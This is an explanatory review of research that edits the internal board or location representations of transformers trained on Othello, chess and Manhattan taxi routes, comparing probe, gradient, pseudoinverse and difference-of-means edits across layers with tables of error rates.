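A model that had only memorised games would not need an internal board. Li and colleagues tested for memorisation by training a second model on 20 million random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. On games from the whole tree, this model's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on all openings and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised move lists cannot explain that result, although some of the same boards can still arise from the other three openings.

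### Recolouring a disc with gradient steps

Li and colleagues then edited the model trained on all openings. They had fitted a nonlinear probe to the output of each of its eight layers. The probes misclassified 11.3% of squares after layer 1, 3.4% after layer 4 and 1.7% after layer 7.

Each test case consisted of a partial game, one square and a new colour for that square. The researchers applied gradient steps to the vector at the last position after layer 4 and after every later layer, using that layer's probe each time.

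On the 1,000 target boards that legal play can reach, the edited model averaged 0.12 top-N errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model. On the 1,000 unreachable boards, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

The baselines are low because the edits changed the legality of only 2.12 squares on average. They are above 2.12 because top-N errors come in pairs, so one newly legal move that the unedited model misses counts as two errors.

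The pairing also limits how many edits can have failed. Any case with an error has at least two, so an average of 0.12 errors per case means that at most 60 of the 1,000 reachable cases (6%) contain an error. For the unreachable boards, the limit is 3%.

### Why the edit starts in the middle and repeats

In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc at C4 after layer 5, but layer 6 restored the old colour from the unedited positions. When they repeated the edit at the later layers, the new colour eventually stayed.

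Starting the edit at layer 4 gave the fewest errors. In the first few layers, the model has not finished computing the board state and the probes are less accurate, so an edit there may damage the activations without clearly encoding the new board. Starting near the end leaves too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

The penalty for disturbing other squares may be unnecessary, since its weight had no consistent effect on the errors. Without the penalty, an edit starting at layer 5 gave 0.22 errors on the reachable boards, and only one of the nine positive weights gave fewer. Gradient steps aimed at one square therefore seem to disturb the others very little, at least in ways that affect which moves are legal.

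### One vector in place of gradient descent

The linear probes that Li and colleagues tried first misread more than 20% of squares at every layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how little those probes picked up by comparing a probe on the model's activations with one that receives only the placement of discs, with no flips applied. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, the probe on activations was 74.5% accurate and the probe on placements 76.8%. When squares were labelled relative to the player, as mine, yours or empty, the accuracies were 98.6% and 80.8%. A linear probe could recover colours that depend on flips only with the relative labels.

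With these labels, Nanda and colleagues could recolour and erase discs using vector addition instead of gradient descent. They used the same trained model as Li and colleagues and counted errors the same way.

| Edit | Method | Errors without edit | Errors after edit | Most cases that can contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour, reachable boards | Gradient steps | 2.68 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Recolour, unreachable boards | Gradient steps | 2.59 | 0.06 | 3% |
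| Recolour | Add "mine" or "yours" | 2.72 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Erase | Gradient steps | 2.73 | 0.11 | 5.5% |
| Erase | Add "empty" | 2.73 | 0.02 | 1% |

The first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the other three from Nanda and colleagues. For recolouring, 0.10 and 0.12 differ by only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, too few to rank the methods. The difference is larger for erasing, with about 20 errors compared with 110.

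Erasing may be easier because the model represents empty squares in a simple way. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to later positions. Nanda and colleagues found that the vectors these heads write for a move point almost opposite to the "empty" direction for the same square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. Adding the "empty" direction therefore largely cancels the record of the move. It does not seem to undo the flips the move caused. The target board keeps those flips, and a model that had reversed them would often have predicted the wrong moves.

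Erasing a disc while keeping the same player to move also creates a position that only a game with a pass could reach. If nobody has passed, black moves when the number of discs is even and white moves when it is odd, and removing one disc breaks this pattern.

Like the gradient edit, the addition has to be applied at several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may partly repair the change, as researchers have observed in language models.

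### Which discs a move depends on

A move is legal if it encloses opposing discs along any of the eight lines from its square, so recolouring a disc that the move would flip doesn't always make the move illegal. Suppose black is to move, D6 is empty, E6, F6 and G6 are white, and H6 is black. Black can play D6 and flip three discs.

- Recolouring E6 makes D6 illegal along this row, because the disc next to D6 is now black.
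- Recolouring F6 or G6 leaves D6 legal, because black still encloses at least E6.
- Recolouring H6 makes D6 illegal along this row, because no black disc closes the run.
- Erasing any of the four discs makes D6 illegal along this row, because it leaves a gap or removes the closing disc.

If D7 is white and D8 is black, D6 is also legal along the column and stays legal after each of these edits.

Li and colleagues turned their edit into a way of measuring how much a predicted move depends on each disc. They record the move's probability p₀, change the contents of one square s, and record the new probability pₛ. The square's saliency is

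Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ,

which is positive if the edit makes the move less likely. Repeating this for every square gives a latent saliency map.

In the maps for the model trained on random games, saliency was high on the squares that made the move legal and, in almost all cases, lower elsewhere. When a move flipped several discs in a line, only the first stood out, such as E6 in the example. When a move was legal along two lines, recolouring a disc on one of them did not remove the prediction. Both results follow from the rules, since a move can stay legal when one of the discs it would flip is recoloured.

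A disc can have some saliency for a move even if the move's legality doesn't depend on it. Suppose there are eight legal moves and recolouring a distant disc adds two more. The correct probability of each original move falls from 1/8 to 1/10, so the distant disc has a saliency of 0.025. A disc whose recolouring makes the move illegal has a saliency of 0.125. Li and colleagues subtract the average over the board, which removes some of this background.

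*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) presents a similar map made from the model's raw scores, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The map also covers moves that are illegal on the original board. In the paper's example, edits that should make a move legal raised its score, and edits that should make a legal move illegal lowered it.

The rules also limit which predictions an edit may change. Recolouring a disc can affect the legality of moves only on its own row, column and diagonals, which contain at most 27 of the other 63 squares.

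The success on unreachable boards is a little less surprising than it seems, because legality depends on separate lines. A board that no game can reach may still consist entirely of rows, columns and diagonals that occur in real games. Later layers that check each line separately would handle such a board correctly. The result rules out the possibility that the model looks up whole boards from training, but it doesn't show that the later layers could handle lines unlike any in the training games.

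### Layers where the board is readable but edits fail

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time to find out where the model uses its representation of the board. Suppose the next move could be C5 or E3. They gave the model C5, then changed its activations to represent the board that E3 would have produced. If the edit worked, the model's scores for the following move should resemble the scores it gives after E3. They measured the resemblance by the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, averaged over 50 games. Because they compared the edited model's scores with the model's own output rather than a list of legal moves, the results are better evidence of where an edit takes effect than of how accurate it is.

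The edits by Hazineh and colleagues worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect, even though linear probes there classified 99.5% of squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer and counted errors against the rules of Othello. Their edits still worked well after move 30, with 0.112 errors compared with a baseline of 1.988. The weaker late-game results of Hazineh and colleagues may therefore come partly from editing a single layer or from how they measured success.

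Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models. Even a model with one layer and one attention head predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. Probes on one-layer models were about as accurate as probes on the first layer of the eight-layer model, which classified 90.8% of squares correctly. However, edits in the one-layer models did not have the expected effect on predictions. A model with four layers and one head behaved like the eight-layer model. They conclude that the shallow networks contain a board state that probes can read, but do not use it to choose moves.

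The one-layer result has another possible explanation. The probe reads the layer's output, and only a linear map to the sixty move scores follows. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of discs, and a linear map cannot in general work out legality from the discs' separate colours. The edit would therefore probably fail even if the layer had used some representation of the board in its own computation.

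Brodjian and colleagues measured readability and editability at all eight layers of a newly trained Othello model. They overwrote the last activation vector with the output of an inverse map, a small network that predicts activations from a board. Probe skill in the table is 0 for a probe that always guesses each square's most common contents and 1 for a probe that makes no errors.

| Where the edit is written | Probe skill | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
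|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0.35 | −0.23 | −1.07 |
| After layer 1 | 0.81 | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| After layer 2 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| After layer 3 | 0.93 | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| After layer 4 | 0.95 | +0.57 | 0.51 |
| After layer 5 | 0.97 | +0.81 | 0.62 |
| After layer 6 | 0.97 | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| After layer 7 | 0.98 | +0.22 | −1.03 |
| After layer 8 | 0.98 | +0.16 | −2.08 |

Probe skill keeps rising through the last layer, but the edit succeeds only after layers 4 and 5. After every other layer, Edit Fidelity is negative, which means the edit made the predictions worse overall than no edit.

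In one of two further tests that help explain this, the researchers overwrote the vector with the inverse map's output for the board that was already there, which should change nothing. The predictions stayed accurate only when the overwrite came after layer 4 or 5. At other layers, overwriting the vector removed something the predictions depended on, whether or not a disc changed colour.

The other test stopped the later layers from reading earlier positions. Blocking this from layer 7 onward raised the model's prediction loss by 0.013, from about 2.03. From layer 6 onward the increase was 0.076, and from layer 5 or earlier it was more than 0.258. By about the end of layer 5, then, the last position holds nearly all the information about the game that the model needs, and the remaining layers work out the legal moves from it.

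An edit before layer 4 is too early because the following layers are still assembling the board from the move list. After layer 6, the model has already begun to work out the legal moves. An inverse map applied at that point deletes this work, while a probe edit changes the board but leaves the results the model computed from the old board. This would explain why both kinds of edit fail after layer 6.

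Repeating the edit is not always necessary. Brodjian and colleagues' pseudoinverse edit changes the vector once, at a single layer, and reached an Edit Index of +0.82.

### Replacing the whole board

Most of these studies change a single disc, but Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* looks for ways to change many at once. Baldwin trained a new eight-layer model on 5 million random games and fitted linear probes to each layer. The model predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions.

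Adding probe directions after layer 4 worked well in an example with two recoloured discs, but had a side effect in another. The edit was meant to turn A1 from white to black, which should not have changed any legal moves. After the edit, the probe also read B2 as black, and the model gave too little probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the board the probe read.

The directions for A1 and B2 overlap, as those for neighbouring squares often do. Baldwin could not tell whether the model stores the squares this way or whether the probe had picked up a correlation between their colours. Baldwin judged that the side effects of this overlap would make separate additions unworkable with ten or more discs.

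The alternative was to write the complete board in one step. For each square, Baldwin chose target values for the probe's three outputs, based on the average outputs for squares with those contents. The pseudoinverse W⁺ of the probe's weights then converts these 192 values, t, into a new activation vector:

x′ = W⁺t.

This edit replaces the old vector entirely, unlike the pseudoinverse edit that changes only the difference between two boards. The new vector uses at most 192 of the 512 dimensions because the edit sets every direction that the probe does not read to zero.

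In about 28,000 such edits, Baldwin gave the model the moves of one game and wrote in the board from another. The error, measured as the total probability of illegal moves, was lowest when the edit came after layer 4 or 5. Earlier edits mostly reverted to the original board, while later ones lacked information needed to work out the legal moves. In one ten-move game edited after layer 4, the probabilities were uneven, but the model still clearly separated legal from illegal moves. Like legal probability mass, this error measure does not penalize the model for failing to predict legal moves.

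A vector built only from board values produces mostly sensible moves, which is good evidence that the probe directions carry much of the information the later layers use. It also shows that the edits are not limited to small changes near the original position.

Baldwin also changed whose turn it is, by adding a "black to play" or "white to play" direction. After an edit at layer 1, the board reading changed only over the following layers, as the model rebuilt the board from the new player's side with some mistakes. In one case it predicted almost exactly the right moves but gave two illegal moves the same probability. The edit worked poorly in the first few moves of a game and more reliably later. These results suggest that the model uses whose turn it is while working out the board, which would explain why changing the turn works best in the early layers and changing a disc works best in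 the middle layers.

### What later replications confirm

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, repeated the recolouring and erasing edits on 1,000 held-out cases. They counted a move as predicted if its probability was above 1%, so scoring did not require knowing how many moves were legal. Average errors were close to zero for single edits and for several edits at once.

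Lee and colleagues compared ordinary probe directions with a probe that builds the direction for each square and colour by combining a vector for the square with a vector for the colour, using the same few colour vectors across the whole board. To recolour a disc, they kept the square's vector and swapped the colour's. This worked as well as adding a separately trained direction, even though the probe had only about 58% as many parameters. They do not claim that the model itself stores the board in two parts.

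Their near-zero errors come partly from tuning. They tried ten edit strengths for every disc in each test case, and every combination of strengths when they changed several discs. This shows that a suitable strength usually exists, but not that a single strength would work across cases. This matters for the comparison with Baldwin, who expected separate additions to fail when many discs are changed.

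Brodjian and colleagues trained their own models and used different scores. On standard Othello, the pseudoinverse edit, gradient steps and the inverse map all had an Edit Index between +0.81 and +0.83, compared with −0.93 for no edit. Reachability made little difference:

| Editor | Edit Index, reachable | Edit Index, unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | +0.79 | +0.84 |
| Gradient steps | +0.84 | +0.82 |
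| Inverse map | +0.83 | +0.79 |

Recolouring one black and one white disc at the same time lowered the scores only slightly, to between +0.72 and +0.78. Retraining the model with different random seeds changed little. Replacing the activations with the average from the ten closest training boards gave an Edit Index of −0.09, so the inverse map's success did not come from recalling similar boards.

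Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. This is evidence that the board can be decoded from more kinds of model, but it does not show that edits would work in them.

### Longer games and human play

The edits above are tested only on the next move. If an edit turns E6 black, the disc should stay black until a white move encloses it and turns it white again. A model could pass every test described here and still revert to the original board one move later, when it processes the move list again.

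The rules also stay fixed, except in separate experiments by Brodjian and colleagues and by Chawla and colleagues with altered versions of Othello.

The unedited model is also less accurate late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how much probability the model gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games and found that it rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Some errors after a late edit could therefore come from the model's lower accuracy on late positions rather than from the edit. Brodjian and colleagues avoid most of this problem by editing after move 20.

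The most important restriction is to random play, where a model needs only the board and the player to move. Li and colleagues also trained a model on human championship games, and its internal board was much harder to read. The best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for random games, and the model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Its saliency maps usually highlighted the squares that made a move legal, but also many others. These extra effects may be correct, since a strong player's choice depends on discs all over the board, but the rules alone are not enough to confirm this.

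Cao and colleagues cite a stronger warning from Vafa and colleagues (2024), who found that a model trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. A model trained on random games did not have these problems. However, it had 20 million training games, while the championship model had only about 112,000, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from human strategy.

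## Removing pieces in chess models

A simulator can list the legal moves in a chess position, but it can't supply the probabilities that a model trained on human games should give them. A middlegame position often has thirty or more legal moves, and players seriously consider only a few of them, so the model gives most legal moves very little probability.

### Likely moves and legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a chess model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves, and complete if it also generates every legal sequence. They cite a 1967 result that no learner can in general achieve both from examples alone, though soundness by itself is possible in theory.

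To compare a model with the full set of legal moves, they collect every move to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%. They divide the number of moves in both this set and the legal set by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a position has thirty legal moves, and the model gives at least 1% to six of them and to no illegal move. The overlap is only 6/30 = 0.20, even though every move the model is likely to play is legal.

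Balogh and Jelasity trained some models on random games and others on games between people or chess engines. The moves predicted by the models trained on random games overlapped more with the set of legal moves. A model trained on the other games with ordinary next-token prediction has no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

A move's likelihood also depends on the players' skill, and Karvonen found that chess models encode an estimate of that skill. In games that began with twenty random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to one model's activations raised its score against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Chess studies therefore measure only whether an edited model's moves are legal on the edited board.

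### Deleting the piece the model was about to move

Karvonen ran the first such test, on 8-layer and 16-layer models trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models read the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") one character at a time.

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen let the model choose a move and then deleted the chosen piece. The edit subtracts a probe direction, such as the one for "my pawn on C2", at several layers and leaves the game record unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the edited model and checked them against the original board and the board with the piece removed.

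| Model | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Deletion | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Deletion | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The edit cuts the illegal share from 59.5% to 8.0% in the larger model.

Of the edited model's moves, 92.0% are legal on the board without the piece but only 85.4% are legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% are legal only because of the deletion. For the smaller model, the figure is at least 8.6%. Karvonen explains that the model moves other pieces onto the emptied square. With the C2 pawn gone, for instance, a queen on D3 can move to C2, which a model that had merely stopped moving the pawn would not do.

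In the position Karvonen illustrates, the edit removed the C2 pawn from the probe's output but also made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct. The probe directions for different squares may overlap, as they did in Baldwin's Othello model. Karvonen doesn't measure how common this blurring is, so it is unclear how many of the remaining illegal moves it explains.

Editing the 8-layer model at just one layer gave these results:

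| Layer edited | Legal without the piece | Percentage points above or below no edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing at layer 1 scored far below the 41.0% for no edit, so the edit there damaged the model's play instead of removing one piece. Editing at layer 8 made almost no difference. As in Othello, the middle layers worked best.

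The strength of the edit matters too. The main results use one strength for all positions. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths in each position and looked for one that gave legal moves, about 98% of moves were legal. That is an upper limit, because the search uses the simulator's answers to pick the strength. Karvonen also tried calculating the strength s from the activations:

s = (A · P − t) / (V · P).

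Here A is the activation vector, P the probe direction for the piece, V the vector to subtract and t the target probe output. Adjusting the strength of the edit to reach the same probe output in every position did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using a single fixed strength.

### Half a million edits

Davis and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a 12-layer model trained on 94 million Lichess games. Their notation splits a move into its starting and ending squares, so a knight's move from B1 to C3 takes two tokens. They measured legal probability mass on the next token only, across 498,058 edits.

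| Edit | Legal mass, original board | Legal mass, intended board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.410 |
| Subtract the probe direction | not given | 0.888 |
| Add activations from six tokens later | 0.550 | 0.620 |

The intended board is the one without the piece, except in the last row, where it is the board six tokens later. The 0.410 figure comes from a second sample of 403,848 edits.

Subtracting the probe direction left the model's top choice unchanged in 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for random vectors of the same length.

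The edits that used later activations produced moves that fitted neither board well. Davis and colleagues took the activation vector from six tokens later in the same game, scaled it and added it to the current one. The sum mixes two positions, so its poor score doesn't show that completely replacing the current activations would fail.

Davis and colleagues used the second sample to test sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of features. Each 768-number vector was rebuilt from a few of 12,288 possible features. They derived deletion directions from these features by training a probe on them and, separately, by comparing their average values with and without a given piece. Neither method raised the legal mass much above 0.410. The small gains were statistically significant because there were so many cases, but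 they hardly changed the model's behaviour.

Part of the problem may be that the board is harder to read from the autoencoder's features. Probes on these features classified at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for probes on the original activations. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder learns whatever features help it rebuild the vector, which need not correspond to individual pieces.

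The best strength changes during the game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested strengths from 0 to 2 in 500 games. The range that worked was narrow, and its centre at move x was roughly

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ,

which falls close to 0.3 within a few moves. At suitable strengths the legal mass averaged 0.92. The larger study used 0.5 throughout, so its 0.888 may be a little lower than the method can achieve.

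### Why probes at the last layer can mislead

In an earlier version of the paper by Davis and colleagues, edits worked best at layers 3 to 7, while probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. This difference helps explain an apparent conflict with Balogh and Jelasity, who conclude that the board states they extracted had no causal role in most of their models.

Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes after the last layer. They calculated which direction of change in the activations there would improve the probe's reading and which would improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular. They also built an opponent that chose legal moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. This opponent often provoked no more illegal moves from the model than one that played at random.

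By the last layer, however, the model has already computed its next move. Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect there, though they worked well in the middle layers. The two sets of results are compatible, because a board that can still be read from the last layer may be left over from earlier computation.

Balogh and Jelasity also found that their model trained on 16 million Lichess games chose legal moves 99.85% of the time in ordinary games. They then tested it against an opponent that looked for the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. This opponent succeeded in about 39% of games after familiar openings and 86% after sixty random moves. Deleting a piece can also create a position unlike any in human games, so some illegal moves after an edit may come from the model's weakness in unfamiliar positions.

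### What a deletion changes elsewhere on the board

Removing a piece can open lines for other pieces, create or lift a check, and pin or unpin a piece. For example, suppose White has a king on E1, a rook on E3, a bishop on C1 and a pawn on H2. Black has a king on G7 and a rook on E8, and it is White's move.

White's rook is in an absolute pin and can move only along the E-file, because leaving it would expose the king to Black's rook. It can still capture Black's rook on E8 without losing a piece in return, which is the move a person would most likely play.

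| Board | Rook moves | Bishop moves | King moves | Pawn moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Without White's rook | none | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Without Black's rook | 13 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 23 |
| Without either rook | none | 7 | 5 | 2 | 14 |

Deleting White's rook puts White in check. The king can step off the file, or the bishop can block on E3, a square it could not reach before. All other bishop moves and all pawn moves become illegal.

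Deleting Black's rook instead removes the pin, and White's rook gains seven sideways moves. Deleting both rooks leaves White's king out of check and opens the bishop's diagonal as far as h6.

Karvonen and Davis et al. both always delete the piece the model is about to move. Deleting one of the player's own pieces can't lift a check on that player's king or release a pin against it. The deletion creates a check only if the piece was pinned and could still move along the line of the pin, like the rook on E3. So in most of their test positions, nearly all the other pieces' moves stay legal.

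A model could therefore do well by never moving the deleted piece and otherwise playing as before. The unedited models put at least 99.7% of their probability on legal moves. If the deleted piece's share were spread proportionally over the other moves, nearly all the probability would still be on legal moves. This strategy would beat the 92.0% and 0.888 that the edits achieved, even though it would not open any of the lines the deleted piece had blocked.

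Scoring only the next token makes it even harder to detect other consequences. When that token is a starting square, it counts as legal if the piece there has at least one legal move. Without White's rook, C1 counts as legal because the bishop can block on E3. The score would be the same even if the model was going to play the bishop to B2 and leave the king in check. Removing Black's rook doesn't change which starting squares are legal, so the seven new moves would not affect the score.

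Some edits delete a king. The rules of chess don't define legal moves for a player without a king, so the simulator needs an extra convention, such as ignoring check for that side.

### Evidence that edits reach other pieces

Karvonen's comparison of the two boards provides some evidence that edits do more than stop one piece from moving. However, moving onto an emptied square requires only that the model treat the square as empty. The results don't show how often the edited model moves a piece through that square.

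Davis and colleagues give a more revealing example. After White's pawn goes to E4 and Black's to D5, their model assigns a 75.8% probability to moving the E4 pawn, which can capture on D5 or advance to E5. The researchers edited four squares at once, removing black pawns from D5 and E7 and adding them on D7 and E5. On the edited board, the E4 pawn can neither capture nor advance.

After the edit, the model assigned almost no probability to moving the E4 pawn and 76% to moving the D2 pawn. The edit didn't touch the E4 pawn, so that pawn must have lost its moves because of the changes to Black's pawns. Most deletions don't test this kind of consequence, but this is a single example.

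The target position is also reachable, since it arises when Black answers E4 with E5. The researchers could therefore have compared the edited model's predictions with the unedited model's predictions after that opening. People usually reply by moving the knight from G1 to F3. The edited model's 76% preference for moving the D2 pawn, a legal but unusual choice, suggests that the edit did not fully reproduce what the model would normally predict.

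A simpler example from Davis and Sukthankar is consistent with the model just avoiding moves with the deleted piece. They removed White's E4 pawn, which the model had given a 76.4% probability of moving. The edited model gave 39% to the D2 pawn and 30% to the G1 knight, both of which could already move before the deletion.

Checks raise another difficulty for Karvonen's models. The game records they take as input mark each check with a "+". In a blog post, Yusuf describes an earlier project by Jon Kutasov and David Steinberg, who found that Karvonen's model relied heavily on this symbol instead of computing whether a piece attacked the king. If so, the model might not respond to a check created by an edit, because the text contains no "+", and an edit that removes the attacking piece would leave the symbol in place. Davis and colleagues use notation that doesn't mark checks, so their model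 can't rely on this shortcut.

None of these editing studies scores opened lines, checks and pins separately. Balogh and Jelasity sort illegal moves into types, but only for unedited models. The types include moving a piece that isn't there, moving one that is blocked or can't answer a check, and jumping over other pieces. Sorting illegal moves this way after an edit would help to distinguish a failed deletion from a failure to work out its consequences.

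They also trained some models to predict all legal continuations with equal probability instead of the move a player chose. This brought the predictions of models trained on human and engine games closer to the full legal set. Editing such a model would allow a much stricter test, since a missing legal move would count as an error rather than a reflection of players' preferences.

### Editing a pin directly

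*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) tests one of these consequences in a different kind of chess model. The model has 270 million parameters and receives the position, not the moves that led to it. It estimates the value of each legal move and recommends the best one.

A linear probe on the trained model's activations detected absolute pins much better than probes on the raw board or on an untrained network. The study then shifted the activations along the average difference between activations for positions with and without a pin. This changed the model's value estimates, which might suggest that the model uses information about the pin.

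The study compared the pin direction with a direction for a broader property, whether a rook, bishop or queen lies on a line with the king. Such an alignment is part of every absolute pin but can also occur without one. At the same strength, this placebo direction had a larger effect than the pin direction, even though the two were nearly perpendicular. The change in value is therefore weak evidence that the model uses pins in particular. The random vectors that Davis and colleagues used as a control would not have revealed this.

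The recommended move also rarely changed, although the value estimates often did. That alone doesn't mean the edit failed, because a pin should affect the recommendation only when it changes which move is best. The edit also leaves every piece in place, so a simulator has no new board from which to compute the correct answer. Deleting the pinning piece, such as Black's rook in the worked position, would create a new board on which the pinned rook's seven sideways moves should become legal.

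## Changing the state in models of city maps, mazes and Rubik's cubes

Most of the Othello and chess tests check whether the model's move is legal on the edited board. In route-finding and puzzle-solving, usually only some of the legal moves lead to the goal. If a researcher edits the current location represented inside a model that gives directions, the model should pick the turn that leads to the destination from the new location.

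### Legal turns and an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride is written as an origin, a destination, the direction of every move ("N", "NE" and so on) and an end token. The model isn't given the taxi's location after the origin, so it has to infer that location from the moves.

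The pick-up and drop-off points come from real taxi records, but the researchers generated the routes as shortest paths, noisy shortest paths (shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances), or random walks.

Vafa and colleagues distrusted legality tests because a model can score well on them without using any information about the board. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

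They therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. Compression precision is 1 if the model always treats such routes alike. Routes that lead to different states should allow different continuations. Distinction recall is the share of these differences that the model reproduces.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
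|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of moves replaced at random | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of moves replaced at random | 0% | 0% | 74% |

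Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from rides that the random-walk model generated between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Some of its streets ran in physically impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. A map reconstructed from correct rides, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the models had not recovered Manhattan's street map.

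However, the reconstruction uses only the model's outputs. A model might represent the map correctly but the taxi's location incorrectly. Editing the represented location can help to distinguish this error from an incorrect map.

### Moving the taxi to another intersection

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, edited the same random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream. To find a direction for an intersection v, they averaged the activations from training rides at that intersection and subtracted the overall average. This difference of means, u_v, requires no probe.

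Their "teleportation" test uses a destination D and two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from D. The prompt gives an origin, the destination D and one move that takes the taxi to X. At that move's position, the researchers change the activations once, at layer 11:

h ← h + αu_T − βu_X, with α = β = 1.5.

Suppose X is one block south of D and T is one block west of D. From X the taxi should go north, and from T it should go east. The edit succeeds if "E" gets the highest score among the eight possible moves and the end token.

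A legality test would be too easy here, because if north and east are legal at both corners, a model unaffected by the edit would pass by going north. To output east, the later layers have to combine the new location with the destination, which the edit leaves unchanged.

With the edit, the model chose the correct move in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections and 0% without an edit. The researchers compared layers and edit strengths on the same 200 scenes, so the 93.0% is probably a little high. They also ran the edit on all 24,877 suitable scenes, which cover 4,202 intersections. It succeeded in at least one scene for 99.3% of the intersections, in more than half of the scenes for 94.0%, and in every scene for 65.8%.

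The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. It shouldn't reach 100%, because a random walk can pass its destination before ending there. The model's prediction after a ride that really leads to T would be a better reference than 100%.

The model can pass the test without placing the taxi exactly at T, because a taxi two blocks west of D should also go east. The random directions mostly represent distant places, so the 8.0% doesn't rule out near misses.

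### Directions for reading and directions for editing

With directions from a linear probe, the success rate was at most 59.0% at any layer that Beckmann and colleagues tested. They made a fuller comparison on the model trained on shortest paths:

| Direction | Current intersection read correctly | Teleportation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.3% | 20.5% |
| Difference of means | 53.9% | 35.5% |
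| Whitened means | 69.6% | 4.5% |
| No edit | – | 2.5% |

Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, made the intersection easier to read but almost eliminated the effect of the edit. Brodjian and colleagues warned about this difference between reading and editing directions.

The best layer for reading the location was also different from the best layer for editing it. In the random-walk model, the difference of means identified the location most accurately at layer 18, but edits worked best at layer 11. The model's representation of the direction to the destination was clearest at layer 16, so an edit at layer 18 probably comes after the model has largely worked out which way to go, much as late edits in Othello come after the model has worked out the legal moves.

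Beckmann and colleagues call this representation of direction the goal compass, a plane in the residual stream in which the angle gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Removing this plane changed the model's highest-scoring legal move in 33.0% of 2,500 prompts, compared with 0.2% for a random plane. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%, but 99.5% of the moves were still legal, so measuring only legality would have missed nearly all of this damage.

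The same teleportation edit worked much less well in models trained on more direct routes. The success rate rose from 3.8% without the edit to 26.8% with it in the model trained on shortest paths, and from 6.3% to 31.5% in the model trained on noisy shortest paths. In three models trained on random walks, it rose from below 0.1% to between 82.2% and 87.4%. Vafa and colleagues' doubts therefore remain more plausible for the models trained on direct routes, although better edit directions might make edits to those models work too.

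### Following a street to the next intersection

A map also has to record where each street leads. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by writing an intersection into the model's activations, feeding the model a move, and measuring which intersection it represented next. This checks whether the edit carries over to the next location.

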